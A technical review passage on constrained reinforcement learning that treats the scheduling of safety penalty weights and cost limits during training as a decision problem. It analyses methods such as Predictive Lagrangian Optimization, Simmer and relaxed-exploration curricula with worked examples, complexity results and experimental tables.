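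The main argument for adjusting the weight during training is therefore that it finds a suitable value with little effort. None of these experiments shows that varying the weight leads to a better final policy than a fixed weight of the same size. A direct test would be to record the value at which an adjusted weight settles, then train new agents with the weight fixed at that value from the start. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test a fixed weight equal to the average of their adjusted one.

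## The training run as a decision process

Dual ascent and PID control set the penalty weight from the costs the agent has incurred so far. Neither method accounts for how the current weight will affect later learning. A strong early penalty might produce an agent that goes on to learn the task safely, or one too cautious to learn it. To consider these effects, researchers treat the whole training run as a Markov decision process in which each step is an epoch of training and each action sets the weight.

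### The outer problem

The state $s_k$ of this outer problem is everything that determines how training will continue from epoch $k$. It includes the policy's parameters, those of any network that estimates future reward or cost, the optimiser's running averages of past gradients, the stored experience and the number of epochs left. The action $u_k$ is the next penalty weight. It can also be the next cost limit, provided that dual ascent or a similar rule turns the limit into a weight, and the current weight then belongs to the state as well. The transition is one epoch of training. It is random because the environment and the agent's exploration are random. The reward is the final return less the violations along the way, so the task is to find

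$$\max_\mu\ \mathbb{E}\Big[J_R(\pi_N) - \kappa \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} v_k\Big].$$

Here $\mu$ is the meta-level controller, the rule that picks each weight, and $N$ is the number of epochs. The violation during epoch $k$ is $v_k$, measured against the true limit $d$ even if the controller is temporarily using a different limit. The coefficient $\kappa$ is the amount of return the designer would give up to avoid one unit of violation.

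The price $\kappa$ reflects how much harm a violation does, so it stays fixed throughout the run, and in a simulator it might be zero. The penalty weight, by contrast, is only a means of steering the inner learner. A designer who can't choose $\kappa$ could cap the total violation instead, but the outer problem is then itself a CMDP with $\kappa$ as its Lagrange multiplier, and the designer faces the same difficulty of finding the right weight in the outer problem.

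The idea of treating a training run as a decision process comes from research on curricula, the order in which an agent practises different tasks. Narvekar and Stone (2018), in *Learning Curriculum Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, define a process whose state is the learner's parameters and whose action is the next task to practise. The reward is the negative of the training time, and the process ends when the learner is good enough at a target task. *DACBench* (2021), a benchmark for controllers that adjust settings during a run, extends this to any algorithm with adjustable settings. The settings are the actions, and the algorithm's behaviour is the transition function. A fixed penalty weight is then a policy that ignores the state. Simmer, a method for scheduling the cost limit, solves a version of the problem in which the limit is the action, and *On Effective Scheduling of Model-based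 Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trains a controller on a "hyper-MDP" of the same kind. People still design most rules for adjusting settings by hand (*Automated Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, 2022).

### Immediate and delayed effects

The final return equals the initial return plus all the gains made along the way. Each epoch can therefore have its own reward,

$$r_k = J_R(\pi_{k+1}) - J_R(\pi_k) - \kappa v_k,$$

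and these add up to the outer objective, apart from the initial return, which no schedule can change. If $V_{k+1}$ is the best total that the controller can still earn after epoch $k$, the value of choosing weight $u$ in state $s$ is

$$Q_k(s,u) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r_k + V_{k+1}(s_{k+1}) \,\big|\, s_k = s,\ u_k = u\,\big].$$

A greedy controller maximises $r_k$ and ignores the second term.

Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026), in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, use the same decomposition to ask when it is optimal to practise whichever task will improve most in the next step. They give three jointly sufficient conditions: all tasks are equally important, practising one has no immediate effect on the others, and practice does not change how much the agent can gain from later training. The third condition is the one that matters for penalty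 weights. It fails whenever the present weight changes the effect of a later weight, which is what an early penalty is meant to do.

Their experiments suggest that delayed effects can be large. The agents had 256 goals, described in text, in a survival game called Craftax. Before training, a language model estimated which goals would help with which others, and the program combined these estimates with measurements of recent progress. When the aim was a single difficult goal, the agent made substantial progress on some goals where agents trained with the usual rule, which follows recent progress alone, made little or none. When all goals counted, the gain was modest for a learner restricted to basic actions and larger for one that could reuse behaviours it had learned. So the benefit of foresight depended on how much the learner could carry over from one goal to another. None of these tasks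 involved a safety penalty.

### A three-epoch example

In a small invented example, training lasts three epochs, and the controller chooses a low or high penalty weight for each. A low weight adds 1 unit of skill and causes 1 violation, unless the agent is already cautious. A high weight adds no skill but makes the agent cautious for the rest of the run. Skill counts as return, and each violation subtracts 0.5.

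| Schedule | Final skill | Violations | Value | Final agent cautious? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low, low, low | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | no |
| high, low, low | 2 | 0 | 2 | yes |
| low, high, low | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | yes |
| low, low, high | 2 | 2 | 1 | yes |
| high, high, low | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |

In the first epoch, a low weight is worth $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$ and a high weight is worth nothing, so the greedy controller chooses low. This doesn't make the agent more cautious, so the controller chooses low again in the second and third epochs, for a total of 1.5. Planning gives high, low, low and a total of 2, because the high weight in the first epoch makes both later epochs worth 1 instead of 0.5.

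A controller that reacts to violations does no better than the greedy one here. If it starts low and switches to high for one epoch after the first violation, it follows the third row and also ends with 1.5. The controller makes the agent cautious only after the violation that triggered the change has already counted against the result.

The planner finds the best schedule by working backwards. Once the agent is cautious, each remaining epoch is worth 1. If it is not cautious and one epoch is left, low earns 0.5 and high earns 0. With two epochs left, both choices total 1. With three left, high totals 2 and low totals 1.5. If a controller looked only two epochs ahead, the two choices would therefore tie at the start, and it might well choose low.

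A greedy controller goes wrong over a wider range of $\kappa$ in longer runs. Over $N$ epochs, always choosing the low penalty gives $N(1-\kappa)$, and one high-penalty epoch at the start gives $N-1$. The early penalty is worthwhile if $\kappa$ exceeds $1/N$, but the greedy controller applies it only if $\kappa$ exceeds 1. In a ten-epoch run with $\kappa = 0.5$, it ends with 5 instead of 9.

If only the final policy counts ($\kappa = 0$), the best schedule becomes low, low, low, because it gives the most skill. However, the resulting agent is not cautious and would keep causing violations after deployment. If the designer also requires a cautious final agent, the best schedules have one high epoch and two low ones, in any order, and all three end with a skill of 2. Timing matters in this example only because violations during training matter. Real training could be different, since a penalty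 at the wrong moment may also stop an agent from learning the task. The comparisons of fixed and adjusted weights in the previous section tested for such an effect on the final policy but did not clearly show one.

### Predictive Lagrangian Optimization

A control engineer who wants to plan ahead would usually try model predictive control. The controller uses a model of the system to predict the results of a whole sequence of actions, finds the best sequence, applies only its first action, and then measures the new state and plans again. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Lagrangian Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, choose the penalty weight in this way. The weight is the control input, the policy's parameters $\theta$ are the state, and the model is the training algorithm's own update rule:

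$$\theta_{i+1} = \theta_i + \alpha\,\big(\nabla J_R(\theta_i) - \lambda_i \nabla J_C(\theta_i)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the policy's learning rate. Before each real update, the algorithm looks for the 20 non-negative weights that minimise

$$\sum_{i=0}^{19} \Big[ J_C(\theta_i)^2 + 0.0001\,\lambda_i^2 \Big].$$

The cost limit in their problems is zero, so $J_C$ equals the violation. The small second term discourages needlessly large weights. The algorithm then updates the policy once with the first weight, $\lambda_0$, discards the other 19, and repeats the calculation from the new parameters.

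Discarding most of the plan is useful because the end of a plan is unreliable. The last weight, $\lambda_{19}$, affects only the policy after the final one in the sum, so the calculation always sets it to zero. The algorithm never applies this weight because it makes a new plan before every update.

The derivative term of PID control also anticipates changes to some extent, but it in effect extrapolates the recent trend. The predictive method can calculate that the trend is about to change, for example because the planned weights will lower the cost.

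This objective still differs from the outer problem defined above because its sum contains no return. Reward enters only through the prediction of how the policy will move. In the three-epoch example, the same kind of objective would select high, low, low, since that schedule has no violations and the fewest high weights. It would select that schedule however little a violation reduced the value. If each violation subtracted only 0.1, the best schedule would be low, low, low, with a value of 2.7, but a controller that minimised violations would still choose high, low, low and give up the extra skill.

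Zhang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the weight that minimises the size of the violation also solves the dual problem. They first show that the cost of the best policy falls steadily as the weight rises. The violation determines the slope of the dual function, so the dual optimum is the weight at which the violation is zero. They assume that return and cost are smooth, strongly curved functions of the policy's parameters, each with a single best point. Neural networks don't generally satisfy these assumptions, and neither does the two-action example, where the cost jumps from 1 to 0 as the weight passes 0.6.

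A further difficulty is that the paper's cost is never negative. If a cost keeps falling as the weight rises but cannot go below zero, it does not reach zero at any finite weight, so no finite weight is optimal under the theorem's assumptions. The term that discourages large weights keeps this from causing trouble in practice, but it allows a small violation.

The experiments covered two textbook control problems. In one, the agent pushes a point mass towards position 0 but must keep it between positions 1 and 5, so the reward pulls it towards the edge of the safe range. In the other, the agent balances a pole on a cart without letting the cart move more than 1 unit from the centre. Zhang and colleagues started the trained policy from points throughout the state space, simulated 200 steps from each, and counted a starting point as feasible if the policy never broke the constraint by more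 than 0.1. The feasible region was up to 7.2% larger than under PID control, with the largest gain on the point mass at the end of training, and the average reward was about the same.

That is a modest improvement over a PID controller with one setting of its gains, and the problems are easy. The measure also covers the safety of saved policies but not violations during training, which are the main reason to plan ahead. Planning would be much harder in larger problems. To predict 20 updates, the algorithm needs the gradients of return and cost for policies that do not exist yet. In these two problems, the equations of motion are known, so a program can calculate what such policies would do. An agent that learns only from experience has no data from its future policies, and its old data become less informative the further the parameters move.

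### Too many schedules and too many states

With ten possible weights and 100 epochs, there are $10^{100}$ schedules. Czarnecki, Jayakumar and colleagues (2018) had the same problem in *Mix & Match*, where they trained an agent that gradually shifts from a simple policy to a complex one and had to schedule the mixture. They point out that grid search and simple forms of Bayesian optimisation, the standard ways of tuning a setting, no longer work when the setting can change at every step. A person can write a schedule by hand, but they warn that a smooth one could miss a better schedule that goes back and forth.

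Working backwards can find the best schedule even when there are too many to try individually. If the three-epoch example lasted 100 epochs, it would have about $10^{30}$ schedules, but working backwards would take only 400 small calculations, one for each combination of epoch, weight, and cautious or incautious agent. The method is fast because the agent has only two relevant states. By contrast, a small policy network with 5,000 parameters, each rounded to one of ten values, has $10^{5000}$ states, before counting the optimiser and the stored data. Narvekar and Stone name three obstacles to learning a good controller: this huge continuous state space, the randomness of training, and the large amount of training each action requires.

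Finding a good schedule takes a lot of computation because a designer can only learn what a weight does by training with it. Dividing the run into five stages and allowing one of ten weights in each would simplify the problem but still leave 100,000 schedules. Spoor and colleagues needed 23 core-hours per run for their robot experiments. At that rate, trying each schedule once would take 2.3 million core-hours, about 40 times the computation of their entire study.

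A designer can avoid repeating the early epochs by saving a copy of the agent and continuing its training with several penalty weights, but must then decide which copies to keep. Czarnecki and colleagues used population-based training, in which many agents train side by side and the weaker ones periodically copy the stronger. They write that a schedule should maximise learning over the whole run rather than the immediate increase. Selecting agents on current performance can work against that aim. After one epoch of the invented example, an agent trained with a low weight leads by 0.5 to 0, so it would replace the agent that had become cautious.

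The controller also observes only part of the state. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020), a survey, describes a version of the curriculum problem in which the controller has no access to the learner's parameters. This makes the problem a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the controller has to infer the state from incomplete measurements. A program that adjusts a penalty weight can usually read the parameters, but nobody knows how to predict from millions of parameters how an agent will respond to its next epoch of training. Most rules therefore use only the average return and cost of a batch of episodes, which are noisy.

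A variation on the example shows how much this ignorance lowers the expected value. Suppose training lasts five epochs, and a high weight makes the agent lastingly cautious only half the time. If the controller can observe whether it worked, the best policy is to apply the high weight once, apply it again if the first attempt failed, and then switch to the low weight, for an expected value of 3.125. But the agent behaves safely under the high weight either way, so the measured cost does not show whether the caution will last. The controller can find out only by lowering the weight and risking a violation. Under this limitation, its best expected value is 3, which a fixed schedule of one high epoch followed by four low ones also achieves.

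### What the hardness theorems imply

*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) compares how hard it is to find an optimal policy when the controller sees all, none or part of the state. If it sees the full state, it can find an optimal policy in polynomial time, meaning that the computation grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. If it sees nothing, the problem is NP-complete, and most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time method exists for such problems. If it sees part of the state, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which is probably harder still. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis add that in this last case there is most likely no efficient way even to carry out an optimal policy, however much computation the controller does in advance.

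The case without observations corresponds to an open-loop schedule. The problem is easier in this case because a plan is just a list of actions, and a program can check its value quickly by updating the state probabilities at each step. A plan that uses observations has to specify an action for every possible history of measurements, and the number of histories grows exponentially with the length of the run.

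The theorem shows that POMDPs are extremely hard to solve in the worst case, which does not prove that finding the best penalty schedule is intractable. The five-epoch example with hidden caution is a POMDP that a person can solve on paper. To prove that penalty scheduling is hard, someone would have to show that any problem from a known hard class can be expressed as a training run. Real training runs may have some regularity, such as smooth responses to small changes in the penalty weight, that makes them much easier than the worst case.

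The favourable result for fully observed problems does not apply here either. The theorem assumes that the states can be listed, so its polynomial running time is polynomial in the number of states. A neural network has far too many states to list, so even a controller with perfect knowledge of the parameters could not use the standard methods.

*The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* reports a different result for POMDPs that run for a limited time, with the controller restricted to policies that have a short description. Finding the best of these policies is complete for NP^PP, a class that lies within PSPACE and is probably less demanding, though still far from easy. Even calculating how well a given small policy performs is hard in the worst case. The restriction is closer to practice, since a PID controller with three gains has a very short description. The 1987 theorem also concerns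 exactly optimal policies, while designers would be satisfied with a schedule that is nearly as good.

### Learning models with computable schedules

Theorists can compute optimal schedules for very simple learners, mainly by using Pontryagin's maximum principle, a 1950s result about steering a system whose changes follow known equations. The principle assigns each state variable a costate, which measures how much the final score would improve if that variable were slightly larger now. The costates depend on the future, so they are calculated backwards from the end. At every moment, the best control moves the state most favourably according to the current costates.

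The gradual version of the two-action example is simple enough to solve this way. There, the probability $p$ of the costly action changes at the rate $0.6 - \lambda$, and the limit is 0.25. Suppose the weight can be anything from 0 to 2, each unit of violation costs $\kappa$ per unit of time, and the run ends at time $T$. The objective is then

$$0.6\,p(T) - \kappa \int_0^T \max(0,\ p - 0.25)\,dt.$$

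The weight $\lambda$ must maximise $q\,(0.6 - \lambda)$, where $q$ is the costate of $p$, so it should be 2 when $q$ is negative and 0 when $q$ is positive. When $q$ is zero, any weight satisfies the maximum principle, and a weight of 0.6 keeps $p$ constant.

Starting from $p = 0.45$, the best schedule sets the weight to 2 for about 0.14 units of time, which brings $p$ down to the limit of 0.25 as fast as possible. It then switches the weight to 0.6, which holds $p$ exactly at the limit without the endless oscillation that dual ascent produced. Near the end, the weight drops to 0 because the objective rewards the final return and little time remains for violations to add up. With $\kappa = 1$, this happens 0.6 units of time before the end, and $p$ climbs to 0.61, more than twice the limit.

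To prevent this, the designer can also penalize the final policy's violation. In this example, a penalty of at least 0.6 per unit is enough, which matches the correct penalty weight from the first section. A formal statement of the outer problem must include a penalty of this kind, or the best schedule will produce an unsafe policy just before deployment.

The solution also depends on information that a real designer lacks. The equation for how $p$ changes contains the number 0.6, so anyone who plans with this equation already knows the correct weight. Planning improves the path to that weight, but dual ascent can be useful even when the weight is unknown.

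*A statistical physics framework for optimal learning* (Mignacco and Mori, 2025) applies the principle to small neural networks. One network, the teacher, supplies the correct answers, and another, the student, learns to reproduce them. When the inputs have very many dimensions, random fluctuations average out, and a few numbers, such as how closely the student's parameters line up with the teacher's, describe the whole course of learning. These numbers follow known differential equations. Optimal control is infeasible on thousands of separate parameters but manageable on these few numbers.

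In one problem that Mignacco and Mori studied, half the training examples were easy and half were hard. The best order was easy-hard-easy, which beat both easy-to-hard and hard-to-easy. But the best order depended on other settings. With strong weight decay, a fixed penalty on large parameters, starting with the hard examples was best, so a schedule that is optimal at one penalty strength can be wrong at another. When the learning rate could also vary, easy-to-hard became the best order. Mignacco and Mori also tried easy-hard-easy on a larger network that classified cluttered photographs. It again beat the two simpler orders, so at least this pattern held outside the solvable model.

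Another of their problems, scheduling dropout, more closely resembles scheduling a penalty. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, which slows learning but makes the final network more reliable. The best schedule used no dropout at first and introduced it gradually once the initial rapid learning had levelled off. With noisier training data, dropout had to begin sooner. The objective was the error at the end of training, and nothing that happened earlier counted. Under those conditions, the result could be an argument for starting a safety penalty low, so that the agent can first learn the task. In the three-epoch example, counting violations during training was enough to make the opposite order best.

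They also note that schedules chosen to give the most progress at each step can improve greatly on constant settings but don't generally give the best final result. For example, in *Meta-Learning Strategies through Value Maximization in Neural Networks*, Carrasco-Davis, Masís and Saxe (2023) studied a method that chooses a network's starting parameters so that it will learn new tasks quickly. They found that looking only one update ahead could do substantially worse than looking several ahead.

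Their objective is also closer to the one that safety requires, because it counts performance throughout learning:

$$\int_0^T \gamma^t\,\big[\eta P(t) - C(g(t))\big]\,dt.$$

Here $P(t)$ is performance at time $t$, $\eta$ now converts performance into reward, and $C$ is the reward lost by applying the control signal $g$. A designer could make $P$ depend on violations and let $g$ be the penalty weight, though Carrasco-Davis and colleagues did not do so. In their simplest model, a single artificial neuron, the best strategy used the most control at the start and accepted a lower immediate reward in exchange for faster learning. More control was worthwhile when the objective discounted the future less, just as the early penalty was more worthwhile in a longer run in the invented example. Computing such a strategy requires tracking how each control signal affects all later learning. Carrasco-Davis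 and colleagues describe this as intractable in general, and managed it by choosing networks simple enough that the equations of learning could be solved.

Even where a formula for the optimal schedule exists, it may require knowledge of the future. *Optimal Learning Rate Schedule for Balancing Effort and Performance* (2026) derives the best learning rate for a learner that values performance throughout training but pays for learning fast. The solution depends on the current performance $P(t)$, the cost of effort $\beta$, and the performance $P(T)$ that the learner will eventually reach. If the effort cost is $\beta$ times the square of the learning rate, for example, Pontryagin's principle gives a rate of

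$$\sqrt{\frac{P(T) - P(t)}{\beta}}.$$

The rate falls as the learner approaches its final performance, which the learner has to estimate because no one knows it at the start. The derivation assumes smooth learning from the full data set, but the formula also worked well in simulations with noisy updates.

All of these models concern supervised learning or similar tasks. *The RL Perceptron* (Patel, Lee and colleagues, 2023) analyses a model that resembles reinforcement learning. A very simple network makes a series of yes-or-no decisions. It receives a reward only if all of them are correct and, in some versions, a penalty otherwise. Its decisions do not affect which situations come next, which removes much of what makes reinforcement learning difficult.

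Patel and colleagues derive schedules for the learning rate and episode length by maximising progress at every update. This greedy method is optimal in the simplest version of the model, because a single number describes the learner and more progress now can never be a disadvantage later. An agent under a safety constraint needs at least two numbers, one for skill and one for caution, and improving one can worsen the other. Patel and colleagues computed these schedules with the penalty set to zero, so they did not derive an optimal schedule for the penalty itself.

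They found that without a penalty, the network learns almost nothing at first because it rarely gets a whole series right. A constant penalty for failing at the task gives it something to learn from in every failed episode, which speeds up early learning. Too large a penalty usually traps the network at a poor level of performance, and one just below that threshold slows the final approach to the best policy. These results suggest starting with a high penalty and lowering it later when, as here, the penalty pushes the network in the same direction as the reward. A safety cost usually pushes against the reward, so a high weight at the start may delay learning instead of speeding it up.

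## Scheduling the cost limit by simple rules

Since nobody can compute the best schedule for a real training run, designers use simple rules. Many of these rules change the cost limit and leave the penalty weight to dual ascent or another method. A limit is easier to schedule by hand than a weight because designers can interpret its units. A designer can decide that a robot may take 10 unsafe steps per episode at first and 25 later, whereas the right weight depends on the scale of the rewards. Researchers disagree about which way the limit should move. Starting strict and relaxing the limit should prevent violations early in training, while starting lenient and tightening it should help the agent learn the task.

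### The safety state

*Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) introduced a strict-first method called Simmer. It gives the agent an extra input, the safety state, which is the part of the cost limit that remains in the current episode. The paper illustrates the need for this input with a robot that has two routes to its goal. Both routes pass through a hazardous area but stay within the limit. They cross at one point, and switching routes there can exceed the limit. A policy that receives only the robot's position has no information about which route the robot has taken or how much more time in the hazard the limit allows.

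The safety state $z_t$ starts at the limit and shrinks with every cost:

$$z_0 = d, \qquad z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c_t}{\gamma_c}.$$

Without discounting ($\gamma_c = 1$), the safety state counts down from the cost limit. After 10 unsafe steps under a limit of 25, it is 15, and a negative value means the agent has exceeded the limit. With discounting, later costs count for less, so the same allowance covers more of them, and dividing by $\gamma_c$ accounts for this. The new safety state depends only on the previous one and the latest cost, so the enlarged problem is still an ordinary Markov decision process.

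The same group had already used the safety state in Sauté RL, where the cost of every episode, not just the average cost, must stay within the limit. Sauté RL replaces the reward with a fixed penalty whenever the safety state is negative. It needs no adjustable penalty weight, and changing the limit only changes the safety state's starting value. For average-cost constraints, Simmer adds the safety state to an existing method such as dual ascent or PID control, which still sets the penalty weight.

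The countdown also lets an agent reuse what it learned under a stricter limit. An agent that has used 15 of an allowance of 25 has 10 left, much like an agent starting an episode under a limit of 10. Other methods use the remaining allowance without changing the limit. *RBGA* (2026), which trains simulated robot hands, takes the remaining allowance into account when selecting actions. This brought the cost within its limit earlier in training, with no loss of reward.

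### A decision problem without a return

Sootla and colleagues had noticed that stricter limits usually led to smaller bursts of cost. They suggest that an agent can quickly learn which actions are extremely unsafe, so a strict limit keeps the early bursts small. They therefore start at a strict limit $d_{\text{start}}$ and move towards the true limit, $d_{\text{target}}$. The decision problem for choosing the steps is

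$$\max_{u_k \in [-\delta,\,\delta]}\ -\sum_k v_k, \qquad d_{k+1} = \mathrm{clip}\big(d_k + u_k,\ d_{\text{start}},\ d_{\text{target}}\big),$$

where $v_k$ is the violation of the true limit in epoch $k$, $\delta$ is the largest permitted change, and "clip" keeps the new limit between the two bounds.

This is the outer problem of the previous section without the return. If an agent never exceeded the true limit while training at $d_{\text{start}}$, keeping the limit there would be a perfect solution, however little reward the agent earned. The heuristics below therefore have to raise the limit to its target themselves.

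Sootla and colleagues call this partially observed problem "a daunting task", especially because they want to solve it during a single training run. They suggest that heuristics may work better than searching for the optimum. They also assume that the agent can solve the task at every limit on the schedule, which matters when choosing the schedule's direction.

### PI Simmer

PI Simmer begins with a preset schedule of reference limits and corrects the actual limit with proportional and integral terms. In each epoch it computes the error, which is the reference limit minus the measured cost, and updates

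$$d_{k+1} = d_k + \mathrm{clip}\Big(K_P\,e_k + K_I \sum_{i=k-T}^{k} e_i,\ -\delta,\ \delta\Big), \qquad e_k = d_k^{\text{ref}} - C_k.$$

Here $C_k$ is the highest cost of any episode in the epoch if every episode must be safe, or the average cost if only the average must be safe. The sum covers a window of recent epochs. After a violation, PID control raises the weight, while PI Simmer lowers the limit.

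Suppose the reference is 20, the current limit is 18, and the worst episode had a cost of 23, so the error is $20 - 23 = -3$. If the errors in the window add up to $-9$, then with the paper's gains, $K_P = 0.01$ and $K_I = 0.005$, the correction is $-0.03 - 0.045 = -0.075$, and the limit drops to 17.925. If the worst episode had a cost of only 14 and the errors added up to 10, the correction would be $0.06 + 0.05 = 0.11$. With a cap of 0.1 on each change, the limit would rise to 18.1.

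The gains are low so that the limit does not jump after every bad episode. The full version also smooths the error and counteracts integral windup by feeding back the part of each correction that the cap removed. Without that feedback, the correction stayed at its cap and could not respond to further violations, and violations became more frequent.

### Q Simmer

Q Simmer learns when to move along a list of possible limits. Its three actions are to lower the limit by one place, keep it, or raise it by one place. The designer supplies a small table of rewards, which depends on how the current limit compares with the worst episode cost:

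| Situation | Lower | Keep | Raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost above the limit by at least $\delta_Q$ | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Cost within $\delta_Q$ of the limit | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cost below the limit by at least $\delta_Q$ | −1 | 1 | 2 |

The controller estimates a value $Q(d,a)$ for each action $a$ at each limit $d$ by Q-learning, a standard method that moves an old estimate a little towards the latest reward plus the best value available next:

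$$Q(d,a) \leftarrow (1-\ell)\,Q(d,a) + \ell\,\big(r + \max_b Q(d',b)\big).$$

The learning rate $\ell$ was 0.05. The controller picks the action with the highest value 95% of the time and a random one otherwise.

Suppose the possible limits are 20, 25, 30 and 35, the current limit is 25, and the worst episode cost 30. With $\delta_Q = 1$, a cost of 30 counts as well above the limit, so lowering the limit to 20 earns a reward of 2. If the old value of that action is 0.4 and the best value at 20 is 0.3, the new value is $0.95 \times 0.4 + 0.05 \times (2 + 0.3) = 0.495$. Keeping the limit at 25 would have earned $-1$, which would normally have reduced the value of keeping it there.

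A designer could skip the learning and always take the action with the highest reward in the table. That rule would respond to a violation at once, whereas Q Simmer responds only after its values have changed, because its state contains only the limit, not whether the agent is currently safe. The update also has no discount factor, so if keeping the limit is the best action and earns 1 in every epoch, its value grows by 0.05 each time. After 100 such epochs, it would take about 100 unsafe ones to bring the value back down, a delay much like integral windup. Random actions may shorten the delay.

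### What the experiments tested

Sootla and colleagues tested both controllers on a simulated pendulum that the agent must swing upright, with a cost for passing through a region on one side. The limit applied to each episode. Apart from an initial burst, both controllers had far fewer episodes over the limit than the same learner with a constant limit. PI Simmer did better than Q Simmer, but it had the advantage that the designer had already decided when the reference limit should rise.

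With an average-cost constraint on the same pendulum, adding the safety state to PPO with dual ascent removed almost all violations. Without the safety state, the learner had trouble converging, though the researchers used default settings and say that tuning would have helped. Gradually relaxing the limit reduced violations further, but at a limit of 35 the violation rate was about the same with and without a schedule. These results cover three seeds. In the static point goal task, where a large hazard lies between a robot and its goal, the safety state made PID control steadier and its policies safer, again over three runs.

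The harder Safety Gym tests used neither controller. The limit simply rose from 10 to 25 in steps of 5, one step every 200 epochs, while PID control set the weight. There were five seeds per task. Both this method and PID control at a constant limit of 25 earned much higher returns than the other safe baselines, which included dual ascent with two learners and LAMBDA, a method that learns a model of its environment. The comparison with plain PID control says more about the schedule. The last two columns convert the reported cost per step into cost per 1,000-step episode, averaged over the whole of training:

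| Task | Final return, PID | Final return, Simmer | Final cost, PID | Final cost, Simmer | Training cost, PID | Training cost, Simmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 26.2 | 25.2 | 25.6 | 24.6 | 25.1 | 17.7 |
| PointButton | 10.5 | 10.4 | 24.0 | 24.4 | 25.6 | 18.3 |
| PointPush | 10.5 | 10.3 | 23.6 | 25.9 | 22.8 | 17.7 |
| CarGoal | 27.5 | 24.0 | 22.7 | 25.3 | 25.5 | 17.8 |
| CarButton | 1.1 | 1.9 | 25.0 | 26.0 | 25.5 | 18.1 |
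| CarPush | 6.7 | 8.0 | 19.4 | 17.6 | 20.1 | 14.4 |

Simmer reduced the cost incurred during training by about 20% to 30% on every task. Final costs were lower on only two of the six tasks, although the paper's conclusion lists lower final costs as a benefit of the method. Final returns were mostly similar, but noticeably lower on CarGoal.

The lower training cost is roughly what one would expect from the schedule. An agent that spent equal time at limits of 10, 15, 20 and 25, and met each exactly, would average 17.5, and five of the six Simmer figures are between 17.7 and 18.3. So the agents followed the stricter limits, which is useful if every unit of cost does harm. But the lower average does not show that they exceeded the true limit of 25 less often, because an agent with a steady cost of 25 would have a higher training cost than Simmer and no violations.

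*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, uses a more suitable measure, the average overshoot during training as a fraction of the limit. On a task where a simulated humanoid runs under a speed limit, all but one of the constrained methods exceeded the limit during training, although all met it at the end.

Two other differences complicate the Safety Gym comparison. Unlike the plain PID agents, the Simmer agents had the safety state, and the two methods used different proportional gains on three tasks. The difference in gains probably matters little, because the reduction was about as large on the three tasks where the gains were the same.

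### What Simmer does not fix

Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that an initial burst of violations remains. A stricter starting limit makes it smaller, but they see no way to eliminate it without further assumptions, because an agent with no model of its environment must take some unsafe actions before it can learn to avoid them.

Simmer also needs more training data because the agent in effect learns a series of policies, one for each limit. In the Safety Gym runs, which used 53,248 steps per epoch, the agent trained for about 32 million steps before it reached the true limit.

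They also concede that both controllers may be unnecessary for average-cost constraints, because a single episode with a very high cost already raises the average enough to push the learner away from the behavior that caused it. In the simple environments, the learner therefore stayed close to its limit after the initial burst. The evidence for the two adaptive rules thus comes from one easy task with a stricter kind of constraint. The software library *OmniSafe* (2023) later included versions of Simmer with PID control among its benchmarked algorithms.

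### How a strict limit can stop learning

Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2024) argue in *Relaxed Exploration Constrained Reinforcement Learning* for starting with a lenient limit. They consider agents that may break the limit in training, for instance in a simulator, but must meet it once deployed. In their small grid world, an agent has to cross at least five river tiles to reach its goal, and the limit is five, so only the straight path meets it. They tested both CPO, an algorithm that builds the limit into each policy update, and PPO with dual ascent. Under the true limit, both learned to stay at the starting point and cross no river tiles. When the limit started higher and came down to five, both found the straight path.

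The three preset schedules tested differ mainly in how long they keep the cost limit lenient. Halfway through training, the exponential schedule has covered about 62% of the distance to the final limit, the linear one 50% and the cosine one 29%. If the limit goes from 100 to 25, it is then about 53, 63 and 78, respectively.

A fourth schedule adapts to the agent. It acts only once the agent's average return and cost have changed by less than about 10% between two successive windows of episodes. If the agent then meets the current limit, the schedule sets the next limit just below the agent's current cost. For example, with a cost of 40, a final limit of 25 and 100 episodes left, the next limit is $40 - (40 - 25)/100 = 39.85$. If the agent's cost is above the current limit, the schedule adds noise to the agent's policy to increase exploration.

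The main experiments used a car robot on three Safety Gym tasks, at a difficulty level with many hazards. Each run lasted 10 million steps, with the true limit in force for the last 5%, and each combination had five seeds. For PPO with dual ascent, the linear schedule raised the final return by 20% to 600% and the adaptive one by 40% to 900%, and the agents still met the final limit. Gains of several hundred per cent are probably due to the low returns of agents trained under the true limit from the start. CPO gained at most 80% and broke the final limit with or without a schedule. Of the three preset schedules, the exponential added the least cost during training and the cosine the most, as their shapes would suggest.

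For CPO, Shperberg and colleagues also bound the total cost incurred during training. Under a linear schedule over $B$ episodes, it is at most $B\,(d_{\text{start}} + d_{\text{target}})/2$ plus an error term for each policy update. Lowering the limit from 75 to 25 over 1,000 episodes therefore allows a total cost of 50,000, compared with 25,000 at a constant limit of 25. A designer could use this bound to choose a starting limit, but only if the error terms are small, and CPO's violations in the experiments suggest that they may not be.

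### Why leniency helps

In a task where an episode earns nothing unless it stays within the limit, a strict limit can remove the entire learning signal. Tzannetos, Kamalaruban and Singla (2025) analyse such a task in *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent*. The agent moves down a binary tree, going left or right $H$ times, and only the leftmost endpoint is within the limit. An agent that chooses at random reaches it once in $2^H$ attempts on average and learns nothing until then. If the limit starts loose enough to accept half the endpoints, about half the attempts succeed, and the agent can learn to go left at the first branch. The limit then tightens, and the agent learns the next branch.

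They prove that the number of attempts then grows as $H^3$ instead of $2^H$. With a 5% chance of failure, their formula gives about 2,750 attempts instead of 4,096 for a tree 12 levels deep, and about 41,000 instead of a billion for one 30 levels deep. The theorem applies when the reward is zero for any episode that exceeds the limit. Under an ordinary penalty weight, the agent still learns something about the task from an unsafe episode, so the difference should be smaller.

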